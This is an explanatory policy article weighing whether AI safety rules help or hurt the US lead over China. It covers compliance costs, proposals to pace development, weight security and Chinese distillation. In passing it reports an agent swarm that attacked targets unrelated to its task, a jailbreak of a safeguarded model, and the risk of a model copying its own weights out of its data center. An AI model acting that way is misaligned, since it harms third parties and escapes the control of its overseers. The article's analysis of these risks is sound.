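# Arguments that AI safety helps the United States win the race with China

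## What the argument claims and what "winning" would mean

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, and both governments see the technology as a source of economic and military strength. AI safety means work and rules intended to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Because of this rivalry, American critics of safety rules often object that the rules cost money and take time while Chinese developers will not wait, so a country that burdens its own companies loses its lead. Some safety advocates and security analysts respond with the competitiveness argument, which is that safety measures would strengthen the United States in this competition.

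An early statement of the argument is *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024), a report by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that lobbied for laws against catastrophic AI risks. The report objects that "We can't lose to China" often ends a conversation about AI governance before it has begun. As the report explains it, the reasoning behind that line is that compliance costs stifle innovation, weaker innovation means less growth, and a country with less growth and older technology has less national and military power. The report then examines one kind of rule, mandatory tests for dangerous abilities before the developers of the most powerful models release a model to the public. It says there is "no real tradeoff" between safety and national security, and concludes that such tests would not make the United States lose the race. It argues that the tests are cheap, that safer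 AI earns the trust businesses need to adopt it, and that the armed forces could still obtain models before public release through partnerships with developers.

That conclusion combines claims that need separate evidence. One claim is that safety reduces the American lead only slightly. The lead is how far American frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) are ahead of Chinese ones, usually measured in months. A stronger claim is that safety adds to the lead. Some people reverse cause and effect and hold that a lead makes safety possible, because a country that is well ahead can slow down and still be ahead.

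The Center's points about cheap tests and unaffected armed forces support only the claim that safety does little to slow the United States. Its point about trust supports the stronger claim that safety helps the United States win. Scott Alexander made both claims in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in late 2025. He wrote that safety rules affect the race so little that it is uncertain whether they help or hurt America, then listed reasons they might help. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes the reverse claim, that winning helps safety. It proposes extending the American lead to buy time for managing risks and to gain leverage in international negotiations. Someone who holds that view may still oppose a particular safety rule today if it would shorten the lead they hope to use for caution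 later.

Four causal routes carry the claim that safety adds to the lead:

- Theft prevention. Measures that stop an AI system from breaking out of a data center also stop foreign spies from breaking in and copying the model.
- Military reliability. Commanders can put an AI system to use only if it behaves predictably, so testing may produce forces that field AI more widely and with fewer failures.
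- Disaster avoidance. A serious AI accident or attack could turn the public against the technology and bring on far harsher rules than the ones now in dispute. Alexander compared this to what the attacks of September 11, 2001 did to aviation.
- Export trust. Foreign governments and companies may prefer American AI if they have good reason to think it secure and well behaved.

### Five meanings of "winning"

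American strategy has long been vague about the goal of the AI race. In a study for the Middle East Institute, Carchidi and Soliman (2024) warned that the US lacked an explicit conception of AI supremacy and that this threatened to undermine its long-term policy. People use "winning" to mean at least five things: having the best models, using AI most widely at home, holding the largest share of world markets, having military superiority, and being first to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything).

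Most writers combine several of these. The Center for AI Policy defined winning as leading in innovation, turning that innovation into growth, and fielding superior military technology. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described the goal in May 2026 as a commanding lead for democracies in model intelligence, adoption and global distribution. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* defines the winner as the country with the largest ecosystem, meaning the one with the most developers using its technology and the most software built on it.

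The two governments also seem to define winning differently. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a decisive strategic advantage, while China is betting on adoption, scale and the integration of AI into physical systems. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, similarly told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to raise productivity across many sectors and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence.

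The value of winning depends on what AI becomes. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander asked who had "won" electricity. Edison grew rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electric light. Being first matters far more if AI leads to superintelligence and the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander's essay on the race, says the loser ends up like Europe if AI is ordinary, but "losing is forever" if AI is godlike.

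A safety measure can help the United States win in one sense and hurt its chances in another. The effects below are plausible in direction, but that doesn't show how large they are.

| Safety measure | Could help with | Could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping models closed and well guarded | Best models, military superiority | World market share, where free Chinese models compete |
| Testing before public release | Use at home, through trust | Best models, if tests delay releases |
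| Cutting off users when safeguards fail | Military superiority, by denying rivals dangerous abilities | World market share |
| Pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance | Use at home, by avoiding a disaster and a backlash | First to superintelligence |

Restricting access to keep a dangerous tool from America's adversaries has already given America's customers a reason to buy elsewhere. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public version of its powerful Mythos model with heavy safeguards. Within days someone found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and an export-control shutdown cut off every user. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes the backlash in industry and among middle powers, which saw a model that a foreign company or government could withdraw overnight as a threat to their sovereignty. Open-weight models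 became more appealing because their developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone can run a copy and nobody can take it back. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

### Compute, models and applications

Alexander divided the competition into three layers, and much of the debate uses some version of his scheme. Compute is the processing power, mainly specialized chips, that companies use to train and run AI. Models are the general-purpose systems that training produces. Applications are the ways people use the models, from internet search to factories and weapons.

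By his account, the United States had about ten times as much compute as China, and its lead in models followed from that. He saw China's best chance in applications, because it already outdoes America in most advanced manufacturing and can overcome domestic resistance to new technology. He described the Chinese plan as "fast follow", in which China would spend about ten years catching up in chips while keeping its models within a year or two of America's, and would deploy somewhat weaker AI in robots, drones and industry sooner than the Americans do.

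The competitiveness argument therefore depends on which layer a rule affects. The safety bills that Alexander had in mind, such as California's SB 53, apply to a handful of very large developers in the model layer, where the American position is strongest. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it yearly for discrimination, so it burdens users in the layer where China hopes to win. Alexander classed the Colorado law as AI ethics rather than safety, but a legislator who hears "AI regulation" may not make that distinction.

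The Strange Loop Canon reply accepts most of these premises but rejects the confident conclusion. It argues that whether safety rules matter depends on which layer decides the outcome and on whether recursive self-improvement takes off, with AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. If self-improvement takes off and the race is close, every month matters, so even a modest slowdown is dangerous. If progress is gradual and applications decide the outcome, the dangerous rules are those that slow deployment.

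Rhodium Group's analysts think three layers are too few and count eight. They add critical raw materials, energy, communication networks and connected devices, and split compute into semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. They think the shorter list makes the United States look stronger than it is, because it leaves out magnets, batteries and device manufacturing, where China can cut off American supply. Safety rules for models barely affect those layers, which suggests that much of the competition will depend on things neither side of the safety debate is arguing about.

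### The competition in late 2026

American models are between four and nine months ahead of Chinese models on most measures. The research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

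Estimates of the American lead have changed considerably within the year. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month gap. In September *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that Western experts generally put the gap at around six months. In November *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a lag of up to nine months. It attributed the lag partly to US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and to a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities.

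The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends on the test. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at a record low of about 3 percent. Two months later, 祁 (2026) reported in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?") that no Chinese model was in the top ten of a leading index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. But the firm behind the index had rebuilt it in late October around harder and more practical tasks, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version. 祁, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the new tests expose a real gap that the old ones missed.

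The gap is narrower in hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the Chinese model, released in October, performed about as well in its tests as the American one, from June. In July, the institute had estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on such tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, and it thinks the gap has stayed about the same since.

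The compute gap is much larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centers has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) calculates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia.

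These numbers fit poorly with the simplest version of the layer theory. Alexander estimated that ten times the compute should give a lead of one to two years, yet the measured lead in models has mostly been well under a year. Chan attributes China's closeness to more efficient methods, smuggled chips, computing rented abroad and distillation, along with real innovation by Chinese researchers. A shorter lead leaves less room for delay, so the claim that safety causes little delay has to meet a stricter test than the one Alexander set.

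China is strong in deployment, and in some respects ahead. Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Beijing wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration of the economy by 2027, though Rhodium Group considers the target vague and hard to measure. JPMorganChase analysts still see a meaningful American lead overall, but say China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse.

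### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

The Center for AI Policy had closed by September 2025. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a post-mortem of the group, blames hiring mistakes and funders who favored research over advocacy. Others still make the Center's argument, often with different priorities. In one agenda, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls for a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year and asks intelligence agencies to counter threats to American AI companies. Anthropic combines its warnings about AI risk with a call for tighter controls on distillation and on China's access to chips. The company has a commercial interest in both controls, though that does not make its position wrong.

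Legislators have found theft the easiest part of the argument to take up. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased model weights. In April 2026, Chan testified before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party at a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". He also recommended common safety protocols with China, a less familiar message for that audience.

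Opponents of safety rules reject the argument because they expect the costs to be larger than its supporters admit. Others reject it because they do not want a race at all. *Please don't win the AI race* argues against victory as a goal even on purely geopolitical grounds. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery disputes the fear behind the race, arguing that China is not going to invade and topple the United States. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the problem is like aviation standards, where the whole system has to work whichever country builds the planes.

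## What safety rules would cost the American lead

The Center for AI Policy and Scott Alexander both estimated that safety rules would cost very little. In 2024, the Center estimated that its mandatory pre-release tests would cost less than 0.5% of a developer's upfront spending on training, provided the rule applied only to developers of the most powerful models. The percentage would be even lower if training costs reached $1 billion by 2027, as forecasters then predicted. The Center did not expect the rule to hurt small companies, because they already cannot afford to train such models.

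In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander estimated the cost of a longer list of duties from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill proposed by the policy analyst Dean Ball. The largest companies would have to publish a safety policy and the rules their models follow, and could not punish whistleblowers. They would also have to test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so. Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, spend $5 million and $15 million a year. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, which makes the tests at most a thousandth of the total. People who work at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested a figure ten times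 higher, or 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, the rules he thought advocates would seek next.

Both figures are estimates. Alexander's depends heavily on multiplying by ten, a factor that came from conversations. The two also assume very different training costs, but an error there matters less than it seems to, because the same tests are a smaller share of a larger training bill. A bigger worry is that the cost of testing may rise above $25 million as models gain more abilities that need checking.

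### From percentages to days

Alexander calculated that the rules would turn a tenfold compute advantage into one of about 9.8-fold, which is 10 divided by 1.02. Combined with his estimate that tenfold compute is worth one to two years, this gives the cost in time. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute is worth the same number of days, so that time depends on the logarithm of compute. A rule that raises training costs by a fraction c then costs

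days lost = (365 to 730) × ln(1 + c) / ln(10)

For a 2% cost the answer is about 3 to 6 days. The Center's 0.5% comes to one or two days.

That conversion from compute to time is doubtful, because it implies a longer lead than the one measured. If ten times the compute gives a lead of only six months, safety rules that use 2% of the compute shorten it by about a day and a half. Under either conversion, the loss is a little under 1% of the lead that the extra compute produces.

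The formula converts money into time, so it doesn't account for rules that make a company wait. A developer whose finished model sits for three weeks until an auditor is free has lost three weeks, however rich it is. Alexander also considered the possibility that he was wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such rules. One rule that raised training costs by 10% would cause a delay of 15 to 30 days. Ten of them would double training costs and cause a delay of three and a half to seven months, roughly the whole current lead. He conceded that costs on that scale might decide a close race.

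### Chip exports as a comparison

Alexander thought that anyone who worries about a 2% cost should worry far more about chips reaching China. He used Institute for Progress projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. It would add 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China directly.

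By the same formula, the drop from 31 to 10 shortens the lead by six to 12 months, and the drop from 10 to 2 shortens it by another eight to 17. These figures overstate the immediate loss, because the projections cover one year's new chips, not all the chips each country owns. But even a tenth of the second loss would be three to seven weeks, several times the loss Alexander estimated from the safety rules. He pointed out that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed safety regulation while working to loosen chip controls. That inconsistency is a fair criticism of Sacks, but it doesn't change how much the rules would shorten the lead.

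American chip policy has since moved partly in the direction Alexander feared. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The same month Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. In July 2026 The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still complaining of "rampant smuggling". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November Amodei wanted Congress to pass three chip-control bills, the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts.

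The United States still has a large lead over China in total compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study for the research group Forethought, estimated the ratio at about nine to one in October 2026. Chan also describes Chinese developers as short of compute, partly because of export controls.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) share Alexander's view of safety rules but not his confidence in chip controls. They argue that the United States can regulate AI at home without stifling competition, but that export restrictions cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

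### Friction, speed and growing rules

Rohit Krishnan, who wrote the Strange Loop Canon reply to Alexander, thinks these estimates leave out the main burden. He says that adding up what a company pays its evaluators makes sense only if their work is separate from everyone else's, and that no organization works that way. New reviewers create "coordination friction", which slows the company down in trying out ideas. Facebook's legal department, for example, employs about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 people, or 2.5%, but he believes the strain on the business is far greater than that. He also doubts that the young researchers whom AI companies compete to hire want more compliance in their jobs. He expects rules to grow once there is an apparatus to enforce them, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after 2001.

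Krishnan is right that speed matters more than money, because the delay from slower research accumulates. A permanent 2% rise in training costs sets American developers back once, by a few days. A permanent 2% loss of research speed sets them back about seven days every year, and a 10% loss about five weeks. To use up a six-month lead in two years, rules would have to slow American research by a quarter while Chinese research continued at full speed. The damage would be worse under recursive self-improvement, since a developer that falls behind also has weaker AI to do its research.

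So the dispute is about how large the slowdown would be, and Krishnan gives no estimate. Alexander's 1% estimate already allows for complexity, staffing and delay, though it may be too low. Krishnan himself notes that the major developers spend enormous sums on evaluations and monitoring. A law that requires what a company already does adds paperwork and legal risk, but not the full cost of that work.

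Facebook is also an imperfect comparison, because its lawyers presumably handle disputes from every part of a business with billions of users. That is closer to the burden of a law like Colorado's than to the burden of a testing rule for a few developers. Krishnan concedes that Facebook must think its legal department prevents enough trouble to justify the slowdown. One commenter on his essay said that the strong researchers he knew mostly wanted AI built with some care, and that many of them had moved to Anthropic. That is an anecdote, but Krishnan offers no better evidence for his worry about recruitment.

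Measurements of the American lead differ by months, so nobody could use them to detect a delay of a few days or even a few weeks caused by safety rules.

Krishnan's prediction that demands would grow has held up better than his claim about friction. Alexander expected the next requests to be audits and chip tracking. He guessed that rules strict enough to slow American AI substantially might arrive only around the time China solved its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s. Within about a year, the head of a leading AI company was asking for a deliberate slowdown, though most of it is still a proposal. Krishnan had described demands growing because regulators expand their own powers, but this request came from a company after a jump in AI capabilities and a serious incident.

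### Amodei's pacing proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, in what became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

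Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would check that they had. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
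3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation and again rejected a general pause. Companies would have to assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. These duties resemble the ones Alexander considered when estimating how safety rules would affect the American lead, although the government could also block a release or a training run.

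Two further principles would directly limit the speed of development. The first is a waiting period, which Amodei suggested should start at 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The second would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. In September he had also considered capping the compute that companies use for capabilities research. According to Parekh (2026), in a December post titled *AI*, he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

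Anthropic has begun to apply a weaker version to itself. An earlier *AI* post (Parekh 2026) lists the steps, which Amodei calls experiments. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make later models more capable. It has postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

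The table sets these delays beside the cheaper rules. It takes every wait at face value and assumes that China's progress is unaffected.

| Measure | Time lost | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release tests at 0.5% of training cost | 1–2 days | Under 1% |
| Alexander's full list of rules at 2% | 3–6 days | 2–3% |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 14 days | 8% |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 42 days | 23% |
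| Proposed 60–90 day wait | 60–90 days | 33–49% |

One wait under the proposed law would therefore shorten the lead by a third to a half, many times as much as testing would. Someone can consistently accept Alexander's arithmetic and still oppose Amodei's plan.

However, the length of a wait can overstate or understate how much of the lead is lost. Researchers still have the previous model during a wait, so they lose only the extra help the new one would have given, but the wait recurs with every major model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, tried to account for this with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors a much longer slowdown. He assumed that the 60–90 day rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. The model projected that the rule would delay the full automation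 of AI research by about two months. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, and five months would be most of the present lead.

Lifland's results would reorder the table. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it throughout, would delay the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research would continue. He thinks this last figure is slightly too low, and all these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

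The effect of a delay on the American lead also depends on how many companies delay. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so when Anthropic alone delays a model, another American company can move ahead and the national lead barely changes. A law that held back all of them would leave no American company free to move ahead.

### If China learns from American models

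All of these shares depend on the assumption that Chinese developers would continue at full speed while the Americans wait. That assumption is unreasonable because the two countries' progress is linked. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that Chinese developers trail so closely because they evade chip controls and practice distillation. In July the company said its Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

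The more Chinese developers rely on American work, the less a pause by American developers shortens the American lead. If Chinese developers made all their progress by copying American models, with a six-month lag, a two-month American pause would not change the lead in the end. They would keep working through what the Americans had already built, then reach the same gap and lose two months themselves. If they learned nothing from American models, the pause would shorten the lead by the full two months. If half of their progress depended on American work, a 60–90 day wait would shorten the lead by about 30 to 45 days.

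Nobody has established the true share, and Krishnan wrote in 2025 that espionage did not seem to be driving Chinese progress.

The waiting period restricts what American developers do with a new model but doesn't stop them from releasing it. A Chinese company that got access could start learning from the model while its American developer was still forbidden to use it for research. The wait therefore protects the American lead better when companies also control who can use the model.

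China might slow down for reasons of its own. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, September 2026) left open whether China would gain ground or face similar trade-offs over safety. Singer thought that Beijing, which had rejected slowing down, might reconsider if Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

### Whether pacing gives the lead away

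Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". According to the summary of this passage in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), democracies can slow down only by the size of the lead that American companies hold over Chinese projects, or those projects could pull ahead. Amodei is therefore promising that the United States would keep its lead, though perhaps a smaller one.

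Parrack goes further, arguing that America's advantage in compute matters more than a few months' lead in models. He estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could then give up some of its lead to work on safety and regain it later. He adds that pacing may not slow development at all, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

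The 1.9 figure is hard to reconcile with the record. If American developers had been moving almost twice as fast, their lead would have grown by many months each year, and it hasn't. Perhaps copying has cancelled out the advantage. Or perhaps compute is only now starting to speed up research, as AI takes over more of the work, which is closer to Parrack's view. He acknowledges that his argument could weaken if China pooled its compute while American companies stayed divided, or if export controls failed.

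Critics see Anthropic's plan to slow AI development as a concession to China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says a country can win the race either by supplying the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that slowing down endangers both. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its developer would find it hard to meet a rule that requires someone to stay in charge of it. Leavy notes that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

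His point about open-weight models applies to fewer models than he suggests. Amodei's proposed law covers only companies at or near the frontier, and in July he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. American companies could still publish weaker models. But they might not be able to publish one that matched the best Chinese releases, and foreign customers compare models at that level. Leavy's fear about superintelligence depends on whether a few months could decide the outcome and on how much Chinese progress would also slow.

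Amodei wants more time for safety than he says the American lead allows. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That lead is too short for a delay of a year or two, so the United States would need a longer lead or an agreement with China. This helps explain why he combines pacing with tighter chip controls. Anthropic has said that a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if the United States and its allies stop both export-control evasion and distillation.

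Lifland believes even that would be too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the United States could sustain alone. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to refuse any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and proposes that Washington threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

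## Protecting model weights and research secrets from theft

A country can lose its lead without slowing down if a rival steals what its companies have built. Training a frontier model takes a skilled team, months of research and a great deal of money, and produces a file of model weights. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimated that this file is likely several terabytes, which makes theft difficult but possible. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and used to sit on OpenAI's board. A thief with enough compute could run the model at once and build on it without paying for the training, which would erase the American company's lead over the thief.

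Safety advocates also want companies to protect model weights, because a developer can block dangerous requests and close abusive accounts only while the model runs on servers the developer controls. Anyone with a stolen copy can train the safeguards away, and nobody can recall it. The limits on access and outgoing data that stop a spy can also stop a capable model from copying its own weights out of the data center. But a model working inside a company already has legitimate access to some of its systems, so defenses against dishonest insiders probably matter more for containing it than defenses against outside hackers.

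### RAND's security levels

The usual scale for this kind of security comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organization RAND. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive was a co-author, summarizes the report in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack model weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop.

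Two years later, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale to research ideas, drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | What it takes to protect research ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security practices |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Industry best practices, with little burden on daily work |
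| 3 | Organized criminals and disloyal employees | Formal data classification, insider-threat programs, divided networks |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The strictest separation of people and information, perhaps with government help |

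Chinese intelligence agencies are the attackers that matter most to the competitiveness argument, and defending against them requires security level 4 or 5. Unlike the lower levels, these would change how a company works.

American companies' security levels are not public, according to *Security*, a talk about data centers and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already take the measures at the lower levels. In May 2025, Anthropic raised its security standard to roughly level 3, saying it aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not state programs that single the company out. Engineers are still working out what level 5 would involve. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which appeared in May 2026, aims for requirements that suit AI data centers and reduce researchers'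 productivity as little as possible.

California's SB 53 doesn't require any of these levels. Since January 2026, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have had to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer by insiders or outsiders. They must follow what they publish or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. They may redact details whose publication would weaken their security. A company could therefore comply by honestly describing level 2 practices and following them.

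SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a model without causing either, that provision would not require the company to tell the state. The law makes security practices more visible, which may push companies to improve them, but it does little directly to protect the American lead.

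### Weights, ideas and distillation

A rival can benefit from American work by stealing model weights, using leaked research ideas, or distilling a model, which requires only ordinary access to it. These three routes call for different safeguards.

| Leak | What the rival gains | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A finished model it can run at once | Few copies, well-guarded servers, limits on who can read the file and on outgoing data |
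| Leaked research ideas | Know-how it can apply to every later model | Sharing each idea with fewer people, vetting staff, training them to be discreet |
| Distillation | Training data for its own models | Checking who customers are, detecting suspicious use, sharing warnings among companies |

Research ideas may be worth more than any single model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year of new ideas lets a developer get the same result with about a third of the compute. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of the models' answers. A rival that stole this method before publication could have improved every language model it trained afterward.

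Ideas are also harder to guard than weights. Companies can keep weights on a few servers, while ideas are in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads. Some important ideas are short enough for a researcher to let slip in a conversation at a party. But a training method is of little use to a thief who lacks the chips and engineers to apply it.

Toner described three thefts to the Senate committee. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google employee, of taking confidential information, much of it about Google's AI chips. It was the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies.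 None of these cases involved the weights of a frontier model, and Toner did not attribute the OpenAI or Mercor thefts to China.

### The distillation allegations of 2026

A rival can distill a model without breaking in, by asking it a great many questions. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but the leading American developers forbid customers to use distillation to build competing products.

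Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best-known of the three.

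Coding and the use of software tools were the main targets. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic said it had traced some of the activity to particular employees of DeepSeek and Moonshot. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, although OpenAI and Google had also reported distillation by Chinese firms.

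The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, later reported on a letter in which Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, well over the February total. The allegation also undercut a theory on the technology blog Interconnected that independent Chinese developers distill because they lack data, while those inside large technology companies can use their parent companies' data.

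In September three US agencies issued a joint advisory that named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI along with the original three. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies alleged that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies thought political leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

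The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment in June. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reported that no company was known to have rebutted the advisory's specific claims.

China's Ministry of Commerce answered for them in July. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In September the ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Neither the denial nor the claim that distillation is common addresses Anthropic's figures.

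American export law offers developers little help. Kevin Wolf, who formerly ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through a company's paid service does not count as exporting it. Developers therefore have to rely mostly on their own terms of service and defenses.

Distillation also worries safety advocates because the copy may not keep the original's safeguards. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote in an April memo that distillers can deliberately strip out security protocols, ASIS International reported. Defenses against distillation also serve safety, since a company that can spot thousands of coordinated accounts copying its model is better placed to spot people using it for cyberattacks. Toner recommends measures that help against both copying and misuse.

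### How much China has gained

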